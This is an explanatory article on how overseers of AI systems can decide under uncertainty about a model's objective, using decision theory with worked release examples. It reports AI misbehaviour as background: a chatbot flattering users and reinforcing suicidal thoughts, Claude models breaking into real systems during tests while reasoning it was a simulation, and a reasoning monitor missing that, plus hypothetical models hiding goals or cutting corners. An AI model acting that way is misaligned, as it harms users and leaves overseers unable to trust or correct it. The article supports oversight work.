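# Overseeing AI systems whose objectives are uncertain

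## What overseers decide and what they do not know about the system

The overseers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are those who decide whether and how people may use it, and when to stop it. An overseer may be a laboratory that decides whether to release a new model, a regulator with the power to seek a recall, or a hospital or bank that buys access to a model and can switch it off. Overseers need to know what the system can do. They also need to know its objective, meaning what its behaviour is actually directed at, which may differ from what the developers intended.

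Overseers rarely know a system's objective for certain. They can act as if the most likely objective were the true one, and often that does no harm. They can also keep a distribution over objectives, meaning a probability for each possible objective, and choose the action that does best across all of them given those probabilities. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, can show how much worse the first approach does, provided the overseer is willing to write the distribution down.

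### Who decides, and what

The companies that build the systems make most of these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for its most serious risks, an internal group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs before release. Leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI (2026) published a second document in May to meet new legal requirements. It keeps the framework as its foundation and lists loss of control among the risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation.

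Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced several decisions of this kind in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had delayed the start of training for the next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main reasons were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment, the match between a system's goals and human values. No incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained one for research on its successors. Amodei announced these decisions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that keeping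 control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can request technical documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission may also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. A Commission spokesman reminded companies of that power on 11 September, after incidents with OpenAI's agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves). According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026),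 this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

Organisations that use AI systems also oversee them, but with a smaller reach. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* obliges those that use "high-risk" systems to put competent people in charge of oversight, to monitor the system, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties, to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

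Government testing bodies supply evidence about AI systems, but somebody else usually decides what to do with it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed for assessing whether advanced systems reliably follow the goals their developers intended.

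### Why overseers have to infer the objective

Unlike a thermostat, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no setting that shows its goal. Developers first train it to predict text, then train it further by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Each step adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded kind of output more likely. No one writes a goal into the system at any step. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) says that training shapes what models do, but that the goals that emerge are "not explicitly encoded".

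Developers know what they rewarded, but the system may have learned something else. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses the standard example, a version of ChatGPT from April 2025. Training had rewarded responses that users liked, and the model unintentionally learned to flatter users, to the point of encouraging dangerous ideas and reinforcing paranoid and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI traced the problem to how it had weighted its reward signals, including user feedback.

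Good behaviour is harder to interpret than obviously bad behaviour. A system that answers politely and correctly during testing may be trying to help, to earn a high rating, or to look safe until its release, and the test transcripts could be identical in all three cases. This problem is called non-identifiability, meaning that several objectives explain the available evidence equally well. It gets worse as systems become more capable, because a more capable system with the wrong objective has more reason to behave well while that is useful to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point, but cautions that evidence of deliberate scheming by today's systems is limited and often anecdotal.

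Even an overseer with complete records can misjudge a system's objective at first. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. Their written reasoning often described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted that description and said the incidents appeared to be an operational failure. It withdrew that reading later in the year, after its researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, from points midway through the record with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the target was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now describes the faults as biased reasoning, a selective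 reading of evidence that favours carrying on, and recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe, and one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning described a simulation.

There may also be no single objective to find. Observers can make reasonable guesses about an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, but researchers dispute which drives to attribute to language models, if any, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out. Researchers can instead observe tendencies that shift with the setting. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a method that moves a model along a scale from −3 to +3 on a given tendency just by changing the standing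 instructions at the start of the conversation. A model may also behave differently once it has tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about hypothetical scenarios poorly predict what an agent built on the same model will do, since the agent receives far messier information and can take far more actions. They concede that the evidence is preliminary.

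Some failures look as if the system has no objective at all. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to models at least 30 times each and split the errors into bias, which goes the same way every time, as it would in a system that consistently pursued the wrong goal, and variance, which differs between attempts. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions alike, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. However, the models date from 2025, and measuring bias requires a known right answer, so the method reveals little about long tasks without one. Anthropic's later results are less reassuring, because Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action fairly consistently, roughly 80% of the time, in a simulated copy of one of the company's tests.

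Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps predict how it tends to behave. Under this definition, an entry on the overseer's list can be a full-blown aim or only a tendency, such as "ignores warnings when a task is nearly finished", and the arithmetic doesn't require the system to have a mind.

### Ability is a separate question

Uncertainty about a system's objective is easily confused with uncertainty about its ability. Researchers distinguish a system's capabilities, which are what it would usually manage if it tried, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. Propensities also affect ordinary performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tests for propensities such as risk aversion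 and giving opinions outside one's competence, which led to predictable differences in performance among systems of similar ability.

Many of the best-known decisions to hold a model back have been based on what the model could do. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI slowed its next model in August 2026 because the model's skill at cyberattacks had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. That finding would stand whatever the model's objective was. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* judges that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity is a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do.

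*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) divides the overseer's uncertainty into how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the overseer's, and its reach, meaning the actions and situations open to it. These interact, so a bad objective may do almost no harm in a system with little skill and no tools but could be ruinous in one that runs a power grid. One clean way to handle this is to assign probabilities to the possible objectives and use the system's ability and reach to determine how much is at stake under each.

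### Probabilities, expected values and best estimates

A probability here is a degree of belief held by the person deciding, which is how Herrmann and colleagues use the term, and not a frequency across many systems. An overseer who gives 90% to the hypothesis that a system does what its developers intended is stating how confident they are, given the evidence so far. Two overseers with different evidence can therefore hold different probabilities without either having made a mistake.

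In the same framework, the overseer picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the action's possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A safeguard with a 20% chance of preventing 30 units of harm and an 80% chance of wasting 5 units has an expected value of 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5 = +2, so it is worth having even though it will probably be a waste. Herrmann and colleagues admit that neither people nor neural networks reliably choose this way, but they defend the rule as a benchmark for how an overseer ought to choose.

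A best estimate summarizes a whole distribution in one value, and there are several ways to choose that value. Suppose an overseer assigns a 40% probability to an agent never exceeding its permissions, 35% to it doing so twice in a thousand tasks, and 25% to twenty times in a thousand. The most likely rate is zero. The median, where the cumulative probability passes one half, is two per thousand. The mean, which weights each rate by its probability, is 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.7 per thousand, which is not one of the rates the overseer considers possible. Each of these is a defensible best estimate, but a reader who sees only the zero would form a very different picture from one who sees only the 5.7.

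Beliefs should move when evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence across every hypothesis on the list.

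Suppose, with invented figures for the flattery problem, that an overseer gives a 20% probability to a chatbot flattering its users and 80% to it giving honest assessments. The overseer shows it a poor essay, which a flatterer would praise 90% of the time and an honest system would praise by mistake 30% of the time. The chatbot praises it. The probability that the chatbot is a flatterer and praises the essay is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that it is honest and praises the essay is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the total probability of praise is 0.42. Given the praise, the probability that the chatbot is a flatterer is 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 43%. This is more than double the original 20%, but honesty is still more likely, so an overseer who wrote down only the most likely hypothesis before and after the test would have recorded no change.

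### A case with numbers

Suppose an overseer can release a newly trained model broadly, release it to a restricted group under supervision, or withhold it. The overseer's three hypotheses about its objective are that the model does what its developers intended, that it cuts corners to finish its tasks, and that it hides a goal of its own. All the numbers below are fictional, and every later calculation uses the same ones. Payoffs are benefit minus harm, in arbitrary units.

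| | Does what is intended (90%) | Cuts corners to finish tasks (9%) | Hides a goal of its own (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | +100 | −50 | −10,000 |
| Restricted release | +60 | +20 | −500 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restriction reduces the benefit of a good system, because fewer people can use it. But supervisors catch most cases of a system cutting corners, and a system with a hidden goal has access to less, though it can still do damage. The zeros in the last row are a simplification, because a laboratory can still use a withheld model internally. Amodei wants risk assessments to cover models in internal use partly for that reason.

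The hypotheses are also simpler than real cases. Corner-cutting resembles what Anthropic found in its own models, while the hidden goal has the least evidence. The list omits the scattered failures that Hägele and colleagues describe, which a real overseer might want to include. Because the hypotheses have no numerical order, the overseer cannot take a median or mean objective, and "does what is intended" is the only best estimate available.

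Many people would call a system "aligned" if they thought there was a 90% chance that it was, and would release it broadly because that brings the most benefit if they are right. This decision ignores the 10% chance that they are wrong.

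## Acting on a single best estimate or on the whole distribution

An overseer who treats the model as certain to do what its developers intended compares payoffs of 100, 60 and 0, and releases it broadly. Using the probabilities that the same overseer wrote down, the expected value of that choice is

0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × (−50) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = 90 − 4.5 − 100 = −14.5.

Even withholding the model, which is worth 0, would have been better. Restricted release is worth

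0.90 × 60 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × (−500) = 54 + 1.8 − 5 = +50.8.

So an overseer who uses the whole distribution restricts the release and expects to do 65.3 units better than one who has the same beliefs about the model but acts on the best estimate.

The 65.3 comes from the differences in payoff between broad and restricted release. Broad release does 40 units better if the model does what is intended, 70 worse if it cuts corners, and 9,500 worse if it hides a goal. Multiplied by the probabilities, these differences come to +36, −6.3 and −95. Corner-cutting hardly affects the choice. If hidden goals were impossible, the probability of corner-cutting would have to exceed 36% before restricted release became the better choice. Nearly all of the case for restriction comes from the 1% chance that the model hides a goal.

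Dropping only the remote hypothesis, a common compromise, does not solve this problem. The overseer would then assign about 91% to the intended objective and 9% to corner-cutting, value broad release at 86.4 and restricted release at 56.4, and still release the model broadly.

Restricted release is the best action only if the model cuts corners, which the overseer thinks is 9% likely. The overseer chooses it anyway because it gives a decent result if the model is fine and limits the damage if it is not.

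An overseer who doubts the 1% estimate can check how far it could move before the decision changed. If corner-cutting stays at 9% and p is the probability of a hidden goal, the probability of the intended objective is 0.91 − p. Broad release is then worth 86.5 − 10,100p and restricted release 56.4 − 560p. The two are equal when p = 30.1 ÷ 9,540, or about 0.32%. Below that, broad release is the best choice, and acting on the single best estimate would have done no harm. Restricted release is best from there up to about 10%, and withholding is best above that. An overseer who is unsure whether the probability is 1% or 5% can therefore choose restricted release without settling the question.

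### The value of including uncertainty

Henrion, in *Catching a plane example and EVIU*, calls this kind of gain the expected value of including uncertainty. Max Henrion is a decision analyst who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject in 1982. To define the measure, write x for the uncertain thing (here the model's objective), a for an action and u(a, x) for the payoff. Let a₀ be the action with the highest payoff when x equals its best estimate, and let a* be the action with the highest expected payoff over the whole distribution. Then

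value of including uncertainty = E[u(a*, x)] − E[u(a₀, x)],

where E stands for the expected value. Both terms use the full distribution, and only the action differs. The result can't be negative, because no action has a higher expected payoff than a*. It is zero whenever both methods lead to the same action, however uncertain the overseer is. The value of perfect information is a different quantity, since it measures the gain from learning the truth, and here the overseer learns nothing new.

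Henrion gives the example of deciding when to leave home for a flight. The drive, the walk from the car park to the gate and the time needed at the gate are all uncertain. A traveller who sets each to its median leaves 80 minutes before departure, with no time to spare, and misses the plane about half the time. Given the whole distribution, the best time to leave is about 110 minutes before departure. Eighty minutes is a good estimate of the journey time but a bad plan, because missing the flight is much worse than waiting a few extra minutes at the gate.

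Morgan and Henrion (2012) argue in *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know*, a chapter first published in 1990, that decision analysis can use a person's awareness of their own ignorance only to the extent that probabilities capture that ignorance.

The measure also depends on the payoff scale. If the overseer multiplied every payoff in the running case by ten, the value of including uncertainty would rise from 65.3 to 653, though the model and the choice would stay the same. An overseer can compare 65.3 with other amounts in the same units, such as the cost of the analysis, but not with a figure that another laboratory calculated on its own scale.

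The figure of −10,000 is a more serious problem, because somebody had to choose it. At −100,000, the value of including uncertainty would be 965.3. At −2,000, it would be zero, and broad release would be worth 65.5. Anyone who wants the uncertainty to matter can therefore make it matter by assuming a worse disaster, and nothing in the formula prevents this. The formula does narrow the argument, though. With the other numbers unchanged, broad release is the better choice only if the harm from a hidden goal is below 3,470 units, about 35 times the benefit of a successful broad release. Two people who put the harm at 8,000 and 50,000 would therefore both reject broad release.

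### When the mean is enough

For some decisions, the value of including uncertainty is zero if the best estimate is the mean. The simplest case is a payoff that is linear in the uncertain quantity. If u(a, x) = b(a) + c(a) × x, the expected payoff is b(a) + c(a) × E[x], which is the payoff at the mean, so the spread of the distribution doesn't affect it.

The agent from the previous section has a 40% probability of never exceeding its permissions, 35% of doing so twice in a thousand tasks and 25% of doing so twenty times. If each breach costs 10 units to clean up, the mean of 5.7 breaches costs 57, so a filter that stops them all for 40 units per thousand tasks is worth buying. The whole distribution gives the same answer, since 0.35 × 20 + 0.25 × 200 = 57. An overseer who used the median would expect clean-up costs of 20, and one who used the most likely rate would expect none. Both would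 turn the filter down and lose 17 units on average. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) points out that planners facing linear costs likewise need to forecast only the average. Nonlinear costs generally require the whole distribution.

The running case has no mean objective, but if the overseer is unsure about the probability p of a hidden goal, they can take the mean of p. The expected values of broad and restricted release are both linear in p, so only its mean matters for a one-off decision. Howard (1988) reached this conclusion in *Uncertainty about Probability*, using the failure of nuclear power plants as an example. He imagines a "definitive number", which is the probability a person would assign if they knew it, and argues that consistency requires them to use the mean of their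 distribution over that number rather than the median, which some had suggested.

The decision can depend on whether the overseer uses the mean, the median or the most likely value. Suppose the overseer thinks it 70% likely that the definitive number is 0.1% and 30% likely that it is 3.1%. The mean is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 3.1% = 1%, which leads to restricted release. The median and the most likely value are both 0.1%, below the tipping point of 0.32%, so an overseer who used either would release the model broadly, at an expected value of −14.5.

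Howard's rule covers a single trial, and Myers (1993) accepts it for that case. *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities* shows that the rule can fail when an action is repeated and the payoff is nonlinear, which matters once many copies of a system are running.

The mean is also enough when the loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose the overseer sets some level a, such as the strictness of a filter, to match an uncertain quantity x, and loses (a − x)². *Certainty equivalence* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes on optimization, separates the part of the expected loss that the overseer can control from the part that they can't. Writing m for the mean,

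E[(a − x)²] = (a − m)² + Var(x),

where Var(x) is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance is a real cost, but it is the same at every setting. The overseer can only shrink the other term, and does so by setting a = m.

Economists extended this result to plans over many periods in the 1950s. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, considered a policymaker who chooses an action in each period using the information available by then. If preferences are quadratic and constraints are linear, the best first action is the same as if every uncertain element were sure to equal its mean. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* states these conditions, which reduce a difficult search for a whole strategy to an ordinary maximization, at least for the first year's decision.

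QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence*, which credits the result to Herbert Simon as well as Theil, checks it numerically. The program finds the best way to steer a quantity that random shocks keep pushing off course, for shocks with standard deviations from 0 to 3. The best correction for a given deviation is the same at every shock size, although the expected loss rises in proportion to the square of the shock size.

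This theorem may not apply to overseeing AI systems, because it covers shocks that arrive whatever the policymaker does, and an overseer is often unsure how the system will respond to the overseer's own actions. Suppose a fault has size 1, a correction of size u removes b × u of it, and the loss is (1 − bu)². The overseer thinks b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. If the overseer acts on the mean, b = 1, and applies a full correction, the expected loss is 0.25. A correction of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.20, so the overseer does better by correcting less. An overseer who is unsure of a system's objective is usually also unsure how it will respond, because a system that means to help and one that means to avoid detection will react differently to extra monitoring.

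The overseer also has to use the right mean. Clarke (1981), in *Certainty-Equivalence and the Theory of the Firm Under Uncertainty*, compares ways for a firm with quadratic profits to estimate the state of its market. Maximum likelihood picks the value that makes the observed data most probable and ignores the firm's prior beliefs. The firm earns more on average if it combines the data with those beliefs by Bayes' rule. It also reacts less to poor data, so it looks averse to risk even though it cares only about expected profit. An overseer who runs ten independent tests and sees no breach has a maximum-likelihood breach rate of zero. If the overseer had initially thought every rate between 0 and 100% equally likely, the mean after those tests would be 1/12, or about 8%.

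### When one kind of error costs more

Under squared loss, ten too many is as bad as ten too few, but the two are rarely equally bad in oversight. Suppose an overseer has to book human checks for a week in which an AI system will handle sensitive work. The number of checks needed follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. Each missing check adds 10 units of loss, and each surplus check adds 1.

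The overseer can decide by considering one extra check at a time. Each saves 10 units if it turns out to be needed that week and wastes 1 unit if it doesn't, so it is worth booking as long as the probability of needing it is above 1 in 11. *Statistical Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the general rule that if each unit of shortage causes a loss of α and each unit of surplus a loss of β, the best choice is the value with a share α ÷ (α + β) of the distribution below it. Here that share is 10/11, or about 91%, which puts the best choice 1.34 standard deviations above the mean, at about 140 checks.

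| Checks booked | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 100 (the mean) | 132 |
| 120 | 70 |
| 140 | 54 |
| 160 | 63 |
| 200 | 100 |

Booking the mean costs 132 and booking the best number costs 54, so the value of including uncertainty is about 78. Booking too few checks is also worse than booking too many. An overseer who booked 200 checks, twice the mean, would still do better than one who booked 100. Using the median or the most likely value instead of the mean wouldn't help, because all three are the same in a normal distribution.

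In a skewed distribution they differ. The agent in the earlier example may exceed its permissions 0, 2 or 20 times in a thousand tasks. Suppose the overseer now has to decide how many breaches a team should be able to investigate. The table gives the expected loss from each capacity under three ways of penalizing a mismatch between capacity and the number of breaches.

| Capacity | Loss is the error squared | Loss is the size of the error | Shortage costs ten times as much as surplus |
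|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most likely) | 101.4 | 5.7 | 57.0 |
| 2 (median) | 82.6 | 5.3 | 45.8 |
| 5.7 (mean) | 68.9 | 7.2 | 39.3 |
| 20 (highest) | 273.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

The mean is best when the loss is the squared error, and the median is best when the loss is the size of the error. When a shortage is ten times as bad as a surplus of the same size, both are poor choices, and the overseer should prepare for twenty breaches even though there is a 75% chance of two or fewer. The most likely value is not the best in any column. It would be best only if every wrong answer were equally bad, which is what overseers in effect assume when they act on the most likely objective. In the running case, they would be treating being surprised by a hidden goal as no worse than being surprised by a little corner-cutting.

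Acting on the mean can also go wrong in the other direction, by giving a rare extreme too much influence. *Certainty equivalence* proves that when the loss is the distance between the action and the uncertain quantity, the expected loss from acting on the mean is never more than three times the minimum, and gives examples that come arbitrarily close to that limit. In one of them, with the probability of the rare event set to 1%, the only available settings are −1 and +1, and the quantity is 99 if the event happens and −1 otherwise. The mean is 0, halfway between the settings, so an overseer who looks only at the mean has no reason to prefer either, but the expected loss is 1 for −1 and 2.96 for +1.

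Here the overseer can safely ignore the 1% case, because neither setting comes near 99. In the running case, the 1% hypothesis determines the best action, because the overseer's choice makes a difference of 9,500 units if that hypothesis is true. An unlikely hypothesis deserves attention in proportion to how much the choice would change the outcome under it, so an outcome that would be equally terrible under every action should not affect the choice.

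### Estimating first and deciding second

Overseers often have to fit a distribution to records of past behaviour before they can use it. Elmachtoub and colleagues compare ways of doing this. In estimate-then-optimize, the planner assumes a family of distributions, picks the member that makes the past data most probable, and then finds the best action for it. In the integrated method, the planner picks the member that would have led to the decisions with the lowest loss on the past data, even if it describes the data less well. The planner can also choose the action with the lowest average loss over the past data, without assuming a family.

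Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that if the assumed family of distributions contains the true one and data are plentiful, estimating the distribution before choosing an action works best and going without a family works worst. Estimating first is better across the whole range of possible losses, as well as on average. If the family doesn't contain the true distribution, the order reverses. Their experiments on stock-ordering and investment problems agreed with the theory, and smaller samples showed similar trends.

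The booking problem shows how assuming the wrong family of distributions can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a system needs 80 checks in 85% of weeks and 200 in the rest. An overseer who fits a normal distribution to the records gets a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of about 43, and books 155 checks at an expected cost of 131. Booking 200 would cost 102. An overseer using the integrated method would book 200 even with a normal distribution, because the method scores each candidate curve by the cost of the bookings it leads to.

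An overseer whose list of objectives leaves out the true one is also working with a wrong family, and has the same reason to use the integrated method. But the method needs past decisions with known losses. A laboratory has plenty of those for ordinary errors and may have none for a model that hides a goal, so the overseer has to rely on judgement for the hypothesis that matters most in the running case.

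### How people choose when the category is uncertain

People do not reliably weigh all the possibilities, even when given the probabilities. Chen, Ross and Murphy (2014), in *Decision making under uncertain categorization*, gave 72 online participants short stories, such as one about a professor with room in her bag for one careers book. The student she is about to meet is 65% likely to study science and 35% likely to study business. The first book is useful to 65% of science students and 3% of business students, and the second is useful to 41% and 78%. The second book is more likely to be useful overall (54% against 43%), but a participant who considered only the likelier major would pick the first. Participants chose the option that was better overall 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

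Participants also made the opposite mistake. When the likelier category had a probability of 90 to 95%, considering that category alone gave the right answer, but participants still picked the other option 24% of the time. Two follow-up experiments added a third option that was best for neither category but best overall when the category was uncertain. Participants chose it 70% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that people often consider several categories without understanding when doing so is useful. Grouping the information by category instead of by choice made participants use several categories more often, whether or not it was appropriate.

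In these stories, a probability of 90% was enough to decide because every payoff lay between 0 and 100%. The most likely hypothesis in the running case also has a probability of 90%, but that isn't enough to decide whether to release the model broadly, because broad release gains 100 units if the hypothesis is true and loses 10,000 if the model hides a goal. Someone who looks only at the probability can't tell these situations apart.

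### A short test for the overseer

Working with the whole distribution takes effort and often changes little. Frederick and Peterman (1995), in *Choosing Fisheries Harvest Policies*, simulated fish stocks of uncertain size and calculated how much managers should adjust their catch limits to allow for the uncertainty. The gain from adjusting was usually small, but large adjustments were sometimes right for a stock with a threshold below which overfishing could cause an irreversible collapse. They advise managers to work out the best adjustment for each stock instead of using arbitrary safety margins. Similarly, if an overseer adds the same margin to every decision, it will be unnecessary for most decisions and may be far too small for the dangerous ones.

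An overseer can check whether a best estimate will do in a few steps.

1. Write down the payoff of each action under each hypothesis, including the unlikely ones. If the same action is best under all of them, take it. The probabilities don't matter.
2. Otherwise, take the action that the best estimate favours, subtract the payoffs of its strongest rival, and multiply each difference by its probability. If the total is negative, the best estimate has picked the wrong action. In the running case the total is 36 − 6.3 − 95 = −65.3.
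3. If the uncertain thing is a number, work out each action's payoff at the mean and at two values equally far above and below it. If the payoff at the mean is the average of the other two, and stays so for wider gaps, the mean is enough. It is also enough if the loss is the square of the error. Booking 100 checks costs 30 units when the week needs 70, nothing when it needs 100 and 300 when it needs 130, so there the overseer needs the distribution.
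4. Find the tipping point, and see whether every probability that the overseer could defend falls on the same side of it. If the probability of a hidden goal could be anything from 0.5% to 5%, the overseer can restrict the release and stop there. If it could be anything from 0.1% to 1%, the range includes the tipping point of 0.32%, and the overseer has to settle on a mean or look for more evidence.

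## Decisions that make the error larger

The third step of that test detects curved payoffs, for which the mean gives the wrong value. Four common features of oversight make the curve sharp: many copies of a system run at once, rules set limits, some actions can't be undone, and developers often release the best-scoring of several candidates.

### Curvature and Jensen's inequality

A function is convex if it bends upwards like a cup, and concave if it bends downwards like a cap. In 1906 the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved that for a convex function f and an uncertain number X,

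f(E[X]) ≤ E[f(X)].

The value of a convex function at the average is never more than the average of its values, and for a concave function it is never less. So someone who acts on the mean will underestimate a loss that accelerates and overestimate a benefit that levels off.

The size of the error depends on how sharply the function bends and how widely X is spread. For a smooth function and a modest spread,

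E[f(X)] − f(m) ≈ ½ × f″(m) × Var(X),

where m is the mean and f″, the second derivative, measures the curvature. The formula is exact if f is quadratic.

The agent may exceed its permissions 0, 2 or 20 times in a thousand tasks, with a mean of 5.7. If breaches compound, so that x of them cause x² units of harm, the harm at the mean is 32.5, but the expected harm is 0.35 × 2² + 0.25 × 20² = 101.4. The difference of 68.9 is the variance of the number of breaches, which agrees with the formula because f″ is 2.

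Suppose that a team can investigate at most five breaches per thousand tasks. The number it investigates is a concave function of the number of breaches, because it rises up to five and then stays flat. At the mean of 5.7 breaches, the team would investigate five and miss 0.7. On average, however, it investigates 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.95 and misses 3.75. A manager who plans with the mean therefore expects the team to investigate more than twice as many breaches as it will on average, and to miss less than a fifth as many.

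Suppose breaches compound in this way and a filter that prevents them all costs 60 units per thousand tasks. A manager who compares that price with the wrong estimate of 32.5 will reject the filter and lose 41.4 units on average by doing so. The wrong estimate would do no harm if the filter cost 20 or 150. Certainty equivalence holds for the loss (a − x)² because its curvature in x does not depend on the setting a.

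### Many copies with one objective

Suppose that ten hospitals buy copies of the model from the running case, which has a 1% chance of hiding a goal. Because the copies have the same weights, there is a 1% chance that all ten have the hidden goal and a 99% chance that none does. If the ten systems were independent, each with a 1% chance of hiding a goal, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and the chance that all ten did would be negligible. The expected number of affected hospitals is 0.1 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

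Real copies share less than this because different instructions and tools can make them behave differently. But they all share whatever training has put in the weights.

The same problem arises with rates. Suppose the overseer's best estimate is that a system commits one harmful act per million tasks, and that its users will give it a million tasks. The overseer could believe that the rate is one per million, or that there is a 10% chance of a bad objective that produces ten harmful acts per million tasks and a 90% chance of an objective that produces none. Under both beliefs, the expected number of harmful acts is one.

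| Over a million tasks | Rate fixed at 1 per million | 10% chance of 10 per million, otherwise none |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful acts | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 10% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.37% | 9.7% |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 3.2 |

For a fixed rate r and n tasks, the chance of at least one harmful act is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which with these numbers is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. This function is concave in r, because once an act is nearly certain a higher rate can't add much. Using the mean rate and ignoring uncertainty about r therefore overstates the chance. The chance of five or more acts is convex in r up to a rate of four per million, because it starts near zero and rises faster as r increases. Using the mean rate understates this chance by a factor of about 26.

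Howard's rule, that only the mean of an uncertain probability matters, still holds for any one task. The chance of harm on the first task is one in a million whether the rate is fixed or depends on an objective that all copies share. After a harmful act, the chance on the next task is still one in a million if the rate is fixed. If the rate depends on the shared objective, we know from the act that the objective is the bad one, so the chance is now ten in a million for every copy.

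If each act does the same amount of harm, none of this affects the decision. It does if total harm isn't proportional to the number of acts. Suppose five or more acts would overwhelm the people who deal with them and cause a further 1,000 units of loss, and a reserve team costing 20 units would prevent this. The expected loss the team prevents is 3.7 units if the rate is fixed and 97 if the objective is shared. An overseer with only the best estimate would use the first figure and not hire the team.

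To correct the error, the overseer should work out the consequences under each objective and then average them, rather than averaging the rate first. The shared objective also makes it worthwhile to stop every copy after the first harmful act. With the 10% chance of a bad objective, this rule cuts the expected number of harmful acts from 1 to 0.1 and gives up only 9% of the tasks. With a fixed rate, it cuts both harm and work by 37%, which a smaller release would also do. The rule requires the overseer to notice the first harmful act immediately, and it assumes that the acts are spread out over time. Copies that respond to the same trigger could all act before anyone stops them.

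It is hard to estimate how often a system with a given objective would fail catastrophically. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that training improves average performance but can fail to control rare catastrophes. Testers may never find a dangerous input, even if the system would eventually meet one in use. But the centre also argues that a system that only pretends to be harmless should fail much more often than a harmless one, because it sometimes chooses to do harm and will occasionally mistake a test for real use. Even a rough estimate of the failure rate could then distinguish the two.

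The centre wants to make such estimates from the network's structure, without finding a dangerous input. In its example, an output is catastrophic only if twenty internal features are all active. If each is active one time in a hundred and they are independent, the chance is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Assuming independence is dangerous for the same reason as with the hospitals. If a hidden goal switched on all twenty features together once in a billion inputs, the chance would be at least 10⁻⁹, which is 10³¹ times higher. In early experiments, the centre's approach had not beaten existing methods based on importance sampling, in which testers draw risky inputs more often than they would occur and then correct for this.

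### Limits and rating categories

Oversight rules often compare a number with a limit, so a small change in belief near the limit can reverse the decision. For example, OpenAI slowed a model when its skill at cyberattacks reached a critical threshold, and a hospital might refuse any agent that exceeds its permissions more than ten times in a thousand tasks.

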